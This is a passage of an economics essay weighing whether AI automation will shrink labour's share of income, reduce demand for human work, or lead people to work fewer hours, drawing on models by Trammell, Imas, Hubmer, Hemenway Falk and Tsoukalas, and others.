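This argument is strongest for entertainment. Hiring a nanny frees up a parent's time instead of using it, and many people would pay for a human nanny however good films were. Trammell could reply that they would stop if robots became better nannies, but that depends on how much parents care about having a human do the job, which is the point in dispute.

Finally, Trammell argues that other things will also stay scarce and compete for the money people save as goods get cheaper. The supply of natural beaches and historical relics is limited. Companies will go on buying legal services and cybersecurity to beat rivals who are buying them too, even if machines provide all of it. Some rich people may never tire of spending on longer life or philanthropy. Mining makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP, while pay in arts, entertainment and recreation makes up less than 0.6 per cent. He sees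 no reason to assume that the smaller one will grow to dominate the economy.

The rich may also compete for status by owning things rather than by hiring people. A billionaire who wants to outdo another can hire more musicians or build a bigger rocket company. If those who prefer to invest save more, they will end up with most of the wealth, and their tastes will have the most influence on demand.

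Trammell admits he could be wrong. People already spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play far better, and it is hard to imagine robot footballers ever drawing bigger crowds than Lionel Messi.

### How faster want creation can lower labour's share

A formula from Trammell's essay can be used to compare his view with Imas's. A person's satisfaction is u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, L is the quantity of human services, and N is the ceiling on satisfaction from machine-made goods, which new products raise. Machines can increase K forever, but L stays at 1 because there is only about one worker for each customer.

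Spending on each kind of good is again proportional to its quantity times its marginal utility, which gives K × e^(−K/N) for machine-made goods and 1 × e^(−1), or 0.37, for human services. In this formula, machine-made goods need no workers, so all spending on human services goes to workers as pay, and all spending on machine-made goods goes to the owners of machines.

When K and N both equal 1, spending on each kind of good is 0.37 and the labour share is 50 per cent. If machines then make five times as much and nobody invents anything, N stays at 1, the last machine-made good is worth only 0.007, and all five units together bring in 0.034. The labour share rises to 92 per cent. If inventors instead raise N to 5 as machine output grows, the last machine-made good is still worth 0.37, all five units bring in 1.84, and the labour share falls to 17 per cent.

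| Machine-made goods (K) | No new wants (N = 1) | New wants lag behind (N = √K) | New wants keep pace (N = K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 43% | 33% |
| 5 | 92% | 41% | 17% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 69% | 4% |

If machines satisfy the new wants, creating wants faster lowers labour's share. An endless stream of new products would therefore hurt workers, rather than save their jobs as some people expect, unless the products need workers. In the middle column, where new wants arrive too slowly to keep up with automation, labour's share falls for a while and then recovers as people eventually get their fill of machine-made goods. We could therefore infer little about where labour's share will end up from a fall in the early years of automation.

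Wages don't move in step with the labour share. With five times the output and no new wants, an hour of human services buys 55 times as many machine-made goods as it did at the start. When new wants keep pace, it buys the same quantity as at the start. A worker who spends her whole wage on machine-made goods is still somewhat better off, because the wider range of goods raises her satisfaction from 0.63 to 0.91. Her share of the economy falls by two thirds only because the machines' owners gain much more. Employment doesn't change in any column, because the formula holds fixed the amount of human services each person provides.

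Computing has fit the pattern in the left-hand column and, more recently, the one in the right-hand column. Patel remarked that the number of transistors in the world has grown perhaps a trillionfold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. Trammell's gloomy description is that the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. Then AI provided a new use. By June 2026, an H100, an Nvidia chip for running AI systems, cost more to rent than three years earlier, although much better chips were available.

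Today's machine-made goods still need workers. Trammell told Patel that, counting the whole supply chain, about half of what Americans spend on computers and electronics goes to the owners of capital, and that this share has been very stable. Most of the other half goes to workers. In Struck and Velic's model (*Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, 2019), labour keeps a substantial share of income despite centuries of automation because demand keeps moving to more sophisticated goods. This can work only as long as people are needed to make those goods.

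### Labour-intensive tastes and cheaper machines

The two forces in the formula have equivalents in American history. *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2018) traces about 400 goods and services back through their suppliers to find how much of each price went to workers' pay, then matches the results to household spending between 1980 and 2015. Throughout that period, richer households spent a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. If tastes are stable, growth alone should raise labour's share of income, because people buy more of what the rich buy as their own incomes rise.

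But machines were also getting cheaper, and firms used them in place of workers. The price of equipment and software relative to consumer goods fell by about 3 per cent a year before 1982 and about 6 per cent a year afterwards. In Hubmer's model, the two effects cancelled out until the early 1980s, so the labour share hardly changed. After that, the effect of cheaper machines was larger, and the labour share fell. The published version, Hubmer (2023), reports the same pattern of household spending.

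Imas and Trammell both cite this research in support of their views. Imas concludes from it that growth pulls spending towards human work even when other forces push the labour share down. Trammell thinks cheap machines outweighed that pull because people kept finding new uses for them, which is the growth in N that he expects AI to speed up. He acknowledges that Hubmer doesn't describe the results this way. Hubmer uses a fixed list of goods categories, so his data can't show whether capital's share rose because firms made the same products with fewer people or because new products replaced the old ones.

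Hubmer also did not measure whether the rich wanted human work for its own sake. People would happily buy many labour-intensive services from a machine if a good one existed.

### Whether today's rich show what everyone will buy

Trammell addressed this point in the comments under Imas's essay. He wrote that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then. If the habits of the rich predicted what everyone would later buy, performers would now receive a large share of spending, but they receive almost none. Someone on $40,000 a year in 2026 spends a smaller share on the human touch than a medieval lord did, because so many other things are for sale.

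Imas replied that performers were a misleading example, since he was thinking of care, education and hospitality. He also rejected the comparison with medieval lords, because they couldn't choose between a craftsman's goods and cheap factory goods. Today's rich can buy almost anything machines make, and they still spend heavily on work done by people.

Trammell answered that today's rich can't buy what nobody has invented yet. One of his formulas, u = N(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), shows how a survey of the rich could mislead. New goods raise N, which makes every unit of machine output, K, more valuable. L is again equal to 1. In his example, N is 10 and K is 5. Suppose inventors later raise N to 100 and K grows to 6.

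| | Before (N = 10, K = 5) | After (N = 100, K = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of all spending | 52% | 20% |
| Income below which people buy no human services | 38% of the average | 67% of the average |
| Share that the very richest spend on human services | 84% | 60% |

In this example, whose numbers are invented, the labour share falls to 20 per cent as everyone gets richer, although human services are a luxury both before and after. An economist who surveyed the first economy might well have predicted a rise, because the poor bought no human services and the richest spent 84 per cent of their money on them. Imas can therefore be right about today's rich and wrong about the future.

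Imas's stronger argument is that the category of human services is broad. Trammell conceded that if medicine and coffee are partly human-intrinsic, spending on such things may have risen greatly over the centuries, which would suggest that it could keep rising. Imas conceded that he had exaggerated how much their questions differed. Both ask whether the appeal of new machine-made goods will outweigh that of human services, and they disagree mostly because they count different things as human services.

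In the interview, Imas used the example of a doctor to explain why he counts so much. Doctors spend much of their time on insurance forms and phone calls to drug companies, and AI could do all of that. If patients would pay more to hear a diagnosis from a human, the job survives, and the conversation becomes the main thing patients buy.

Some doctors could lose their jobs to AI even if every patient insists on seeing a human. Suppose a doctor now spends 30 minutes on each patient, 10 of them talking. If AI does the rest, the same doctors can see three times as many patients. Some doctors will then lose their jobs unless patients want three times as many appointments or conversations three times as long.

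Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to settle whether new wants need human workers. They would need to ask customers what they would pay for a service that machines provide entirely, and what they would pay if a human did one particular part. If patients valued an appointment at £45 with AI alone and £60 with a doctor delivering the diagnosis, the human part would be worth £15. Researchers would have to repeat this for hundreds of services, and even then, as Patel pointed out, they couldn't ask about products that don't exist yet.

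### Horses and people

People who expect AI to make workers obsolete often compare them to horses. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, but by 1960 tractors had cut the number of farm horses and mules to about 3 million. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) argues that the comparison leaves out most of the steps in the argument.

Demand for human labour depends on how much people spend, how much of that spending goes to activities that use human labour, and how much labour each activity uses. Demand would fall to zero only if no spending paid for human work at any stage, including designing the product, delivering it or cleaning the building where machines make it. The money people save when AI does a job has to go somewhere, and Albrecht thinks some of it will always pay for human work, whereas horses had no other work to move to.

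Imas gives a different reason to think machines won't replace people as they replaced horses. A farmer wanted a ploughed field and didn't care what pulled the plough, but a patient who wants a human nurse gets a worse service if a machine replaces the nurse. He accepts that the argument fails unless enough buyers feel this way about enough jobs.

Albrecht also reports that labour takes 67 per cent of value added in the American industries that buy the most software, and 55 per cent in those that buy the least. So decades of heavy spending on software haven't driven workers out. But most of that software was made for people to use, and industries with many office workers have the most reason to buy it. Software that does the whole job might have a different effect.

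To show how extreme a collapse would have to be, Albrecht supposes that AI fully automates 85 per cent of the economy and that human labour accounts for at least 30 per cent of the remaining 15. Labour's share would then be at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on his choice of 15 and 30 per cent, and Trammell argues that both could keep shrinking. The bound also hardly contradicts Trammell, who says his main worries about inequality would apply almost as much if labour's share settled below 5 per cent as if it fell to zero.

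Albrecht points out that labour's share of income can fall without demand for labour falling. With a fall from 60 to 4.5 per cent, total pay would stay the same if the economy grew 13-fold, and rise if it grew more. That growth would take about 125 years at 2.1 per cent a year, the rate in Keynes's forecast. If AI took over 85 per cent of the economy and caused the same fall within twenty years, growth would have to average nearly 14 per cent a year for total pay not to fall.

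Even then, most workers might not share in it. Trammell points out that a few star entertainers could take most of what remains. A singer can perform for a million people at once, so fans could spend a great deal on human music that employs very few people. Care is a better hope for mass employment than concerts, because each nurse can look after only a limited number of patients, provided that patients still want a person to do it.

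## Whether displaced workers can pay for what they want

Patients who want a human nurse create a job only if someone pays the nurse. Most people live on what they earn, so those who lose their jobs to machines may want as much as before but be able to buy far less. Some writers conclude that firms would lose their customers and the economy would shrink. For example, in a widely read scenario that Citrini Research published in February 2026, AI replaces office workers, the loss of their salaries cuts spending, and a recession follows.

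### Why firms might lay off their own customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain in *The AI Layoff Trap* why competing firms may not keep workers for the sake of sales, even though managers know that people without wages buy less.

Suppose seven equal firms sell the same product. A worker costs £100 a day and an AI system does her job for £30, so replacing her saves £70. She recovers £30 of her lost pay from benefits or a worse job, which leaves her £70 poorer. If she used to spend half her income on this industry's products, the industry loses £35 of sales. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that replaced her loses only £5, and its six rivals lose the other £30.

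For each job automated, the industry loses ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, η is the share of the wage that the worker recovers, and λ is the share of her income that she spends on the industry's products. In an industry of N firms, a firm that saves s by automating the job gains if s is more than ℓ/N.

Suppose the extra cost of automating a job rises steadily from nothing for a firm's easiest job to £100 for its hardest. Each firm then automates jobs until the extra cost reaches its own gain of £65, so it replaces 65 per cent of its workers. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole £35 of lost sales and stop at 35 per cent.

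| Jobs automated | Extra profit per original job | Average income per original worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £100.00 |
| 35% | £6.13 | £75.50 |
| 65% | £1.63 | £54.50 |

Workers lose the most, but owners also earn less than they would have if they had stopped automating sooner. When there are more competitors, each firm bears a smaller share of the sales lost because displaced workers spend less, so it automates more.

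The result is harsher if automating a job adds no extra cost, displaced workers replace none of their lost income, and they used to spend £90 of every £100 on the industry's products. The table shows how much one firm gains or loses per job.

| | Its rivals keep their workers | Its rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its workers | £0 | −£77 |
| It automates | +£57 | −£20 |

Each firm does better by automating, whatever its rivals do. So all seven automate and lose £20 a job, and each would have a reason to break any promise to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing each automated job by the amount of sales other firms lose when the job is automated, which is £30 in the milder example. A universal basic income would help workers but would not change the firms' decisions, because it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates.

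The argument depends heavily on what owners do with the £70 they save. In the basic model, they spend none of it on the industry's products. If they spent half their profits there, the milder example would have no excess automation. In the harsher one, they would have to spend £90 of every £70 saved to eliminate it. But the model covers only one industry, so it leaves out money that owners spend elsewhere, even though that money becomes someone's income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that adding more industries would make the problem worse, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. That follows only if owners' extra spending elsewhere doesn't offset those cuts.

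In this model, firms always sell everything they make, but at a lower price when customers have less money. The losses in the first table are in pounds, so they don't include what buyers gain from cheaper products.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for mass layoffs accompanied by falling profits, a combination that would be hard to explain with ordinary theories of cost-cutting. They accept that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to produce it. In June 2026 Imas told Patel that economy-wide figures showed hardly any effect of AI on employment.

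### Where the saved wages go

The standard reply, which also answers the lump-of-labour theory, is that all the money a firm saves on wages still gets spent by someone. The AI supplier spends its £30 on chips and electricity. The other £70 goes to customers through lower prices, or to the owners, who can spend it, build something with it, or put it in a bank that lends it out. Total spending therefore need not fall.

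New wants don't sustain demand if displaced workers have no income to spend on them. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most ten of each a day. When machines take over the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so the rest of the capacity goes unused.

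Imas also gives an example with money, in which workers spend 90p of each extra pound they receive and owners spend 20p. A further £38 of spending doesn't depend on income. If workers get 60 per cent of income, people spend 62p of the average extra pound, and output settles at 38/(1 − 0.62), or £100. Suppose AI cuts the workers' share to 5 per cent and cheaper goods raise the fixed spending to £40. People then spend only 23.5p of the average extra pound, and output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about £52.

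Imas thinks such a collapse unlikely, because it requires owners who want nothing more and don't invest what they save. He doubts that owners would stay satisfied for long, since people have kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and cosmetic surgery. In his example, new wants would have to raise the fixed spending from £40 to about £77 to bring output back to £100. The example leaves out investment. Patel found it hard to believe that people with very capable AI would see no point in building more data centres.

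So the reply gives good reasons to expect total spending to hold up, but they don't show who will spend the money or on what.

### When owners save more than workers

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, show that spending can fall even when owners are far from satisfied. In their model, workers spend everything they earn. Owners, the richest tenth, also like holding wealth for its own sake and save more of each extra pound as they get richer.

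Output starts at 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. AI then takes over more tasks, which raises the owners' share to 43 per cent and would eventually let the economy produce 10 per cent more. If the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, owners go on consuming and investing 40 in total. Since workers spend exactly what they earn, the owners' income equals what they consume and invest, so it also stays at 40. That 40 is now 43 per cent of output, so output falls to 40/0.43, or about 93. Workers' pay drops from 60 to 53, and unemployment rises even though the economy could produce more than before.

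Fornaro and Wolf find that the central bank can turn this slump into a boom by setting interest rates that keep everyone employed. Investment then surges, and workers consume less at first but more than before once the new machines are running.

The central bank may have trouble maintaining full employment. Early on, firms need less labour, so they will keep everyone on only if wages fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut pay in cash terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must accept some inflation. Later, when the investment surge ends, workers' weak spending matters more. The interest rate needed for full employment may then be below zero, and the central bank can't cut rates that far.

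A government can help by taxing owners to subsidise wages. Labour then costs firms less, which restrains prices, and workers have more to spend. If everyone already has a job, though, the extra consumption takes resources away from investment. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not forecasting a slump and note that fast growth could encourage owners to spend more.

Investment may not make up for lost consumer spending indefinitely, since most investors expect to have customers eventually. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, warns that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output and could leave the consumer market too small to reward AI innovators.

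The result also depends on how many people own the machines. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, found that automation lowers consumption in the long run if it mostly replaces low-skilled workers, hinders their retraining, makes old equipment obsolete and enriches only a few owners. Consumption rises if productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. Using American data, Bayraktar placed the current economy near the boundary between these cases, but assumed several of the model's important numbers.

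### When the result depends on what other firms do

In the layoff trap, a firm automates no matter what it expects its rivals to do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes towns where a firm's best choice depends on what its rivals do. The firms are local services, such as law offices and design studios, and all of them already use AI. Each firm can keep a team of specialists, which lets it charge more and spend a smaller share of its revenue on AI, or it can let AI do the team's work.

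Suppose clients from outside the town spend £160,000 a year at each firm. A firm with a team pays £100,000 in wages, and its workers spend £60,000 of that at the town's service firms. After paying for AI, firms with teams keep 90p of each pound of sales, while automated firms keep 40p but pay no wages. Each firm sells £220,000 a year if they all have teams and £160,000 if they all automate.

| One firm's yearly profit | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
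|---|---|---|
| It keeps its team | £98,000 | £44,000 |
| It automates | £88,000 | £64,000 |

This firm should do what the others do, whether they keep their teams or automate. Either outcome can last, although every firm earns more when all have teams. With these figures, a team pays for itself only while at least two thirds of the firms have one. Firms that reorganise at different times must also guess what the others will do. From the same starting point, they may rebuild their teams if they expect the market to grow, or automate if they expect it to shrink.

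A small improvement in AI can remove the better outcome, in which every firm keeps its team and earns £98,000. If automated firms kept 45p of each pound instead of 40p, a firm that automated while the others kept their teams would earn £99,000. Every firm would then automate, and each would earn £72,000.

Banerjee and Wang propose a levy on automated firms, with the money going directly to firms with teams. The levy could end once the teams were back. They also find that local ownership doesn't remove the problem, because the fees for AI still leave the town. In the world economy as a whole, those fees remain as income for AI suppliers, and their effect on jobs depends on what the suppliers and their owners buy.

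### Whose wants get met

The people in Banerjee and Wang's town want the same things in both situations, but have less money to spend on them when firms automate. This can happen even when total spending doesn't fall. Suppose 100 families earn £40,000 each, and each spends £4,000 on care for an elderly parent, which is enough in total to pay ten carers £40,000 each. Automation then leaves 99 of the families with £10,000 each, which food and rent use up, and one family with £3.01 million. The families' total income is still £4 million, and just as many parents need care. But the 99 families can't pay for it, and the rich family needs only one carer. It may also hire a cook, a gardener and a violin teacher, and invest the rest.

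Even if people value human-intrinsic goods as much as Imas expects, the tastes of a few owners would then decide which of those goods provide jobs. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Investment used to provide work too, because people had to build the factories, but robots may build the next ones. Imas replies that if many owners invest, the return on capital may fall, and they will then consume more.

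People without capital could also work for one another. Suppose they spend half of any income on each other's services and half on machine-made goods. If owners pay them £1 million for services, they spend £500,000 of it among themselves, then £250,000, and so on, until their total income reaches £2 million. Half of that, £1 million, goes back to the owners for machine-made goods. If owners hire nobody, people can still swap haircuts for childcare, but they have no way to pay the owners for food or electricity.

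Trammell is less worried about people who have some savings. He told Patel that if machines become productive enough to replace most workers, either interest rates will probably be very high or machine-made goods will get cheaper very fast, so a small sum will soon buy a lot. He thinks this would fail only if AI fell in a narrow range where it was good enough to take many jobs but not to make goods much cheaper. The argument doesn't apply to people with no savings, and he accepts that the range may be wider for poor countries, which own little of the world's capital.

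Governments can also give people an income that doesn't depend on wages. Imas favours a national investment fund that pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does, from shares that nobody can sell. In the example of the 100 families, dividends would let the 99 pay for care again, and if they still wanted people to provide it, the carers would get their jobs back.

### Growth without human consumers

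The argument that automation will make demand collapse assumes that firms need people to buy things. *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026) calls this a fallacy. A company gains nothing by feeding lions, however much they would eat, because lions give it nothing in return. Firms want customers who offer something useful, and other firms can do that. An AI company could buy energy, sell its products to other AI companies, and use the proceeds to acquire more land and machines. The essay suggests that people in such an economy would have little of value to trade for what they need.

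*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that if AI systems also decide what to consume, the measured size of the economy will depend, through prices, on their preferences as well as people's. Trammell told Patel that GDP counts only final consumption and investment, so whether such an economy appears to grow depends partly on whether statisticians treat its machines as consumers.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI cover the investment that further automation needs. Suppose output is 100 and automation needs 20 of investment a year. The owners of the machines and AI receive 40 and save 40 per cent of it, which is 16, so the other 4 has to come from workers' savings. If the owners' share of output rises to 55 per cent, they save 22,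 which covers the whole investment. Even if output fell to 95, they would save nearly 21. Breakaway can therefore happen while the economy shrinks, if income moves to owners fast enough.

Edhan and Hellman explain who could finance the machines, but not why anyone would want more of them. Rungcharoenkitkul's warning applies if investors build machines to sell to consumers, but not if owners, or AI systems acting for themselves, value growth for its own sake, as cousin_it supposes. Growth therefore doesn't strictly require human consumers, so firms' need for customers can't guarantee that people will have money to spend. cousin_it's scenario also requires AI companies that control land and energy and can refuse to share them. While people and governments own those companies, they can claim part of what the machines produce and spend it on whatever they want, including each other's work.

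## Whether people still choose to work when necessities are cheap

People with money to spend can still take the gains from automation as free time. Cheaper necessities affect that choice much as a pay rise does, because an hour's wages buy more.

### What a pay rise does to working hours

A pay rise lets a worker afford more free time, which economists call the income effect. But each hour off now costs her more in lost wages, which encourages her to work longer. This is the substitution effect.

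Suppose a woman earns £20 an hour and works 40 hours a week. She stops there because another hour of free time is worth as much to her as another hour's pay. If her last pound is worth one point of satisfaction, an hour's pay and an hour of free time are each worth 20 points. The table shows what an hour's pay would be worth to her after various changes if she kept working 40 hours.

| | Weekly income | Value of her last pound | Pay for an hour | Value of that pay |
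|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £800 | 1 point | £20 | 20 points |
| She wins £400 a week for life | £1,200 | 0.6 | £20 | 12 |
| Her pay rises by half | £1,200 | 0.6 | £30 | 18 |
| Her pay rises by half and new products appear | £1,200 | 0.8 | £30 | 24 |

An hour off is still worth 20 points. After the lottery win, she cuts her hours sharply because only the income effect applies. The pay rise gives her the same extra money, but she cuts her hours only a little because each hour off would now cost her £30. If new products give her more to buy, she works longer. Higher pay can therefore shorten or lengthen the working week, depending on how quickly each extra pound becomes less valuable to her as her income rises.

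### Working hours since 1870

Some historians think industrialisation lengthened the American working year at first. Robert Whaples cites an estimate by Margo that annual hours probably rose by about 10 per cent over the nineteenth century. The long fall in hours came later. *The times they are not changin'* (Huberman and Minns, 2007) covers 12 countries in Europe and North America from 1870 to 2000. DataHub's *Working Hours* reports that the average worker's year roughly halved over that period, to between 1,340 and 1,840 hours. People gained shorter days, two-day weekends, public holidays and paid leave.

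Project Syndicate's claim that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s fits the United States much better than Germany or Japan. The figures below for annual hours per worker come from JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a Japanese compilation of OECD data.

| | 1985 | 2016 | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,714 | 0.64% |
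| Germany | 1,666 | 1,396 | 0.57% |
| France | 1,654 | 1,507 | 0.30% |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,541 | 0.15% |
| United States | 1,882 | 1,822 | 0.10% |

The data are better for comparisons over time than between countries, and they include part-timers, so some of the fall may reflect more part-time jobs. Hours have kept falling in Europe. Eurostat's *Average work week nearly 36 hours in the EU in 2025* (2026) reports that people worked an average of 35.9 hours a week in their main jobs, down from 36.9 in 2015. The Dutch averaged 31.9 hours and the Greeks 39.6.

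Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that this slow decline in working hours is the normal pattern and that the steady hours of the post-war United States are an exception. They find that hours fall by a little under 0.5 per cent a year across countries and over the long run. They explain this with a model in which tastes never change and the income effect slightly outweighs the substitution effect, however rich people get.

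Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017) write the rule for hours worked, h, as h(t+1)/h(t) = γ^(−ν), where γ is the factor by which productivity grows each year and ν measures how far the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and ν is 0.2, hours fall by about 0.4 per cent a year. At that rate, a 40-hour week shrinks to 33 hours in fifty years, as Krusell (2016) forecast for workers generally in *How much will you work in the future?*. Consumption grows by 1.6 per cent a year, so people take about four fifths of each year's productivity gain as goods.

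Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, dispute that people work less simply because they are richer. They used surveys from 160 countries and averaged hours over everyone aged 20 to 59, including people without jobs. By this measure, Americans work about 30 hours a week, about the same as in 1900. Men work less than they did then, but more women have paid jobs. The figures leave out cooking, cleaning and childcare at home, so part of the increase in women's paid work is a shift from unpaid work.

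Gethin and Saez find that teenagers and people over 60 work much less in rich countries. They attribute this to schools and pensions, because income no longer predicts working hours at those ages once they account for schooling and pension coverage. But a country has to be fairly rich to keep its teenagers in school and pay pensions to its old people. Fusion Magazine's *America is Still Working* (2024) makes this argument about the United States, where hours per adult are 23 per cent lower than in 1900. Retirement accounts for 59 per cent of the fall in men's employment there between 1967 and 2000. Americans seem to have taken much of their extra leisure at the end of their lives instead of through a shorter working week.

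### Why the fifteen-hour week did not arrive

Keynes correctly predicted that working hours would fall, but he greatly overestimated how far. If hours fell by 0.45 per cent a year, the European working week would not reach the fifteen hours he predicted until about 2220.

In *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) estimate that the average worker worldwide put in about 3,200 hours in 1800 and 2,100 in 2025, while output per hour rose 24-fold. Over the whole period, each 1 per cent rise in output per hour went with a 0.15 per cent fall in hours. At that rate, an eightfold rise in output per hour would shorten a 50-hour week to about 37 hours. For the week to fall to fifteen hours, people's response would have to be almost four times as strong.

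Slower growth explains little of this. Fusion Magazine partly blames it, because American output per hour grew by 2.5 per cent a year between 1915 and 1959 but by only 1.6 per cent between 1969 and 2019. Had the faster rate continued from 1969 to 2019, output per hour would have ended up about 55 per cent higher. If working hours responded to that increase as Andreescu and colleagues found, a 40-hour week would be less than three hours shorter.

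New wants are an obvious candidate for the rest, but nobody has measured their total effect on hours. Advertising alone can't account for the gap. Even if it lengthened the American factory year by 18 per cent, as one estimate suggests, a 40-hour week would still be about 34 hours without it. The historian Jan de Vries thinks eighteenth-century households did more paid work because shops offered them a wider variety of goods. Andreescu and colleagues allow that this may be true of some groups, but they think British workers worked longer mainly because they were too weak to refuse. Wages were very low, and average height in Britain fell between the 1770s and the 1840s, which is hard to reconcile with people working extra hours for luxuries.

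New products may help explain why people in every rich country work far more than fifteen hours a week, but they don't explain why some work so much more than others. Andreescu and colleagues find that an hour's work produces about as much in Germany, France and Sweden as in the United States. American output per person is 20 to 30 per cent higher, entirely because Americans work longer. Germans can buy the same phones and watch the same films as Americans, yet they work fewer hours a year, whether or not by choice.

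Krusell thinks the tax cuts of the 1980s help explain why Americans stopped reducing their hours. Gethin and Saez find that people in high-tax countries work less, but that the direct effect of taxes disappears once they account for limits on working time and how many workers have formal contracts. Andreescu and colleagues add that hours in Europe began to fall long before taxes were high.

Inequality matters because workers can take productivity gains as free time only if they receive them. Project Syndicate argues that most of the gains after the 1980s went to the well-off, and Krusell notes that most American workers' wages stagnated. Someone whose pay has hardly risen in forty years has little extra income to trade for free time. Studies of emulation suggest that people may also work longer to keep up with richer neighbours.

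The sharpest disagreement is over whether workers choose their hours at all. Andreescu and colleagues call the response of hours to productivity a "political" elasticity. Most of the fall in hours came between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were strong, and it was larger in Europe, where the labour movement began. Fusion Magazine replies that employers and workers could agree to shorter weeks only because output per hour was growing so fast, and that some firms shortened theirs without any law. Both can be true because productivity limits how much time off is possible, while bargaining affects how much of it workers get. But the hours of self-employed people, who have no employer to bargain with, have moved in the same direction as everyone else's, which looks more like the effect of social norms or a taste for leisure than of union power alone.

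Demand for free time may also level off, as demand for cloth and steel did. Andreescu and colleagues suggest that an extra hour off mattered more to someone working 60 hours a week than it does to someone working 40 with several weeks' holiday. If so, Keynes may have overestimated people's desire for leisure as well as underestimating their desire for goods.

### Products that make free time more attractive

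New products can also reduce work by making an evening at home more enjoyable. If a new game makes an hour off worth 26 points instead of 20 to the woman in the example, she will cut her hours even at £30 an hour and with new goods to buy.

Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Cheap Thrills*, point out that recreation prices and hours of work have both fallen over the last century. They built a model in which wages, recreation prices and hours can all follow steady trends, fitted it to data from OECD countries, and concluded that cheaper recreation can explain a large fraction of the decline in hours. Boppart and Krusell explain the same decline with rising productivity alone. The two causes are hard to separate because wages rose while recreation got cheaper, and national data contain few periods in which only one changed.

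Comparing groups of people gives a better test. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017) studied American men aged 21 to 30. Since 2004, these men's working hours had fallen more than those of older men, and they had taken up video games and other recreational computing. They might have been playing more because they were working less, so the researchers used time diaries to estimate how people normally divide extra free time among activities. They call an activity a leisure luxury if it takes a more than proportional share of that extra time.

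Suppose people with 10 per cent more free time usually spend 20 per cent more time on games. If a group's free time rises by 10 per cent and its gaming by 50 per cent, the extra free time explains less than half of the increase. Aguiar and colleagues infer from increases like this that games have got better. They estimate that better games would reduce younger men's work by 1.5 to 3.0 per cent, or half an hour to an hour a week for a group that averages 35 hours. That is 38 to 79 per cent of the gap in working hours that opened between younger and older men. The published version (2020) again found that recreational computing is distinctly a leisure luxury for young men, meaning that it takes up a larger share of their free time as that time increases.

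The method counts any increase in gaming that extra free time can't explain as an effect of better games. If young men also played more because their friends did, the estimate would be too high. Still, the result is in the same direction as the small fall in employment that followed the arrival of television.

Better leisure may also explain why Americans don't work much longer than they did in 1980. Trammell and Jones's figures imply that an hour's pay has become much more valuable to them since then, if wages kept up with consumption. On its own, that should have made people want to work much longer. But if streaming, games and phones made an hour off more valuable too, people could have kept the same hours. Another possibility is that most people's wages grew more slowly than consumption.

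The supply of new games creates a want for them, but games cost very little per hour of enjoyment, so a keen player needs to earn little to satisfy it. Many new products like these could leave people with plenty of wants and little reason to work.

### What people do when money arrives without work

Lottery prizes isolate the income effect because they make people richer without changing their hourly pay. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) links the tax records of American workers to state lottery prizes paid between 1999 and 2016. It compares winners' earnings before and after the win, and checks the results against people who won later.

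Households earned about $2.30 less a year for every $100 of extra wealth, or about $2,300 less for a prize of $100,000 after tax. Because winners saved most of the money for later years, Golosov and colleagues also worked out the effect of each dollar set aside for a given year. Winners earned 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings, and spent 60 cents more.

Households in the poorest quarter cut their earnings by $1.30 for every $100 they received and spent most of the money on things to buy. Those in the richest quarter cut their earnings by $3.10 and favored working less over spending more. This is roughly consistent with wants being satisfied gradually, although richer people may also find it easier to reduce their hours or retire.

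The size of the effect differs between countries. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied Swedish lottery players and estimated that each extra dollar won reduces lifetime earnings by 17 cents for someone who wins at 20 and by 4 cents for someone who wins at 60. Neither study found that people quit work in large numbers.

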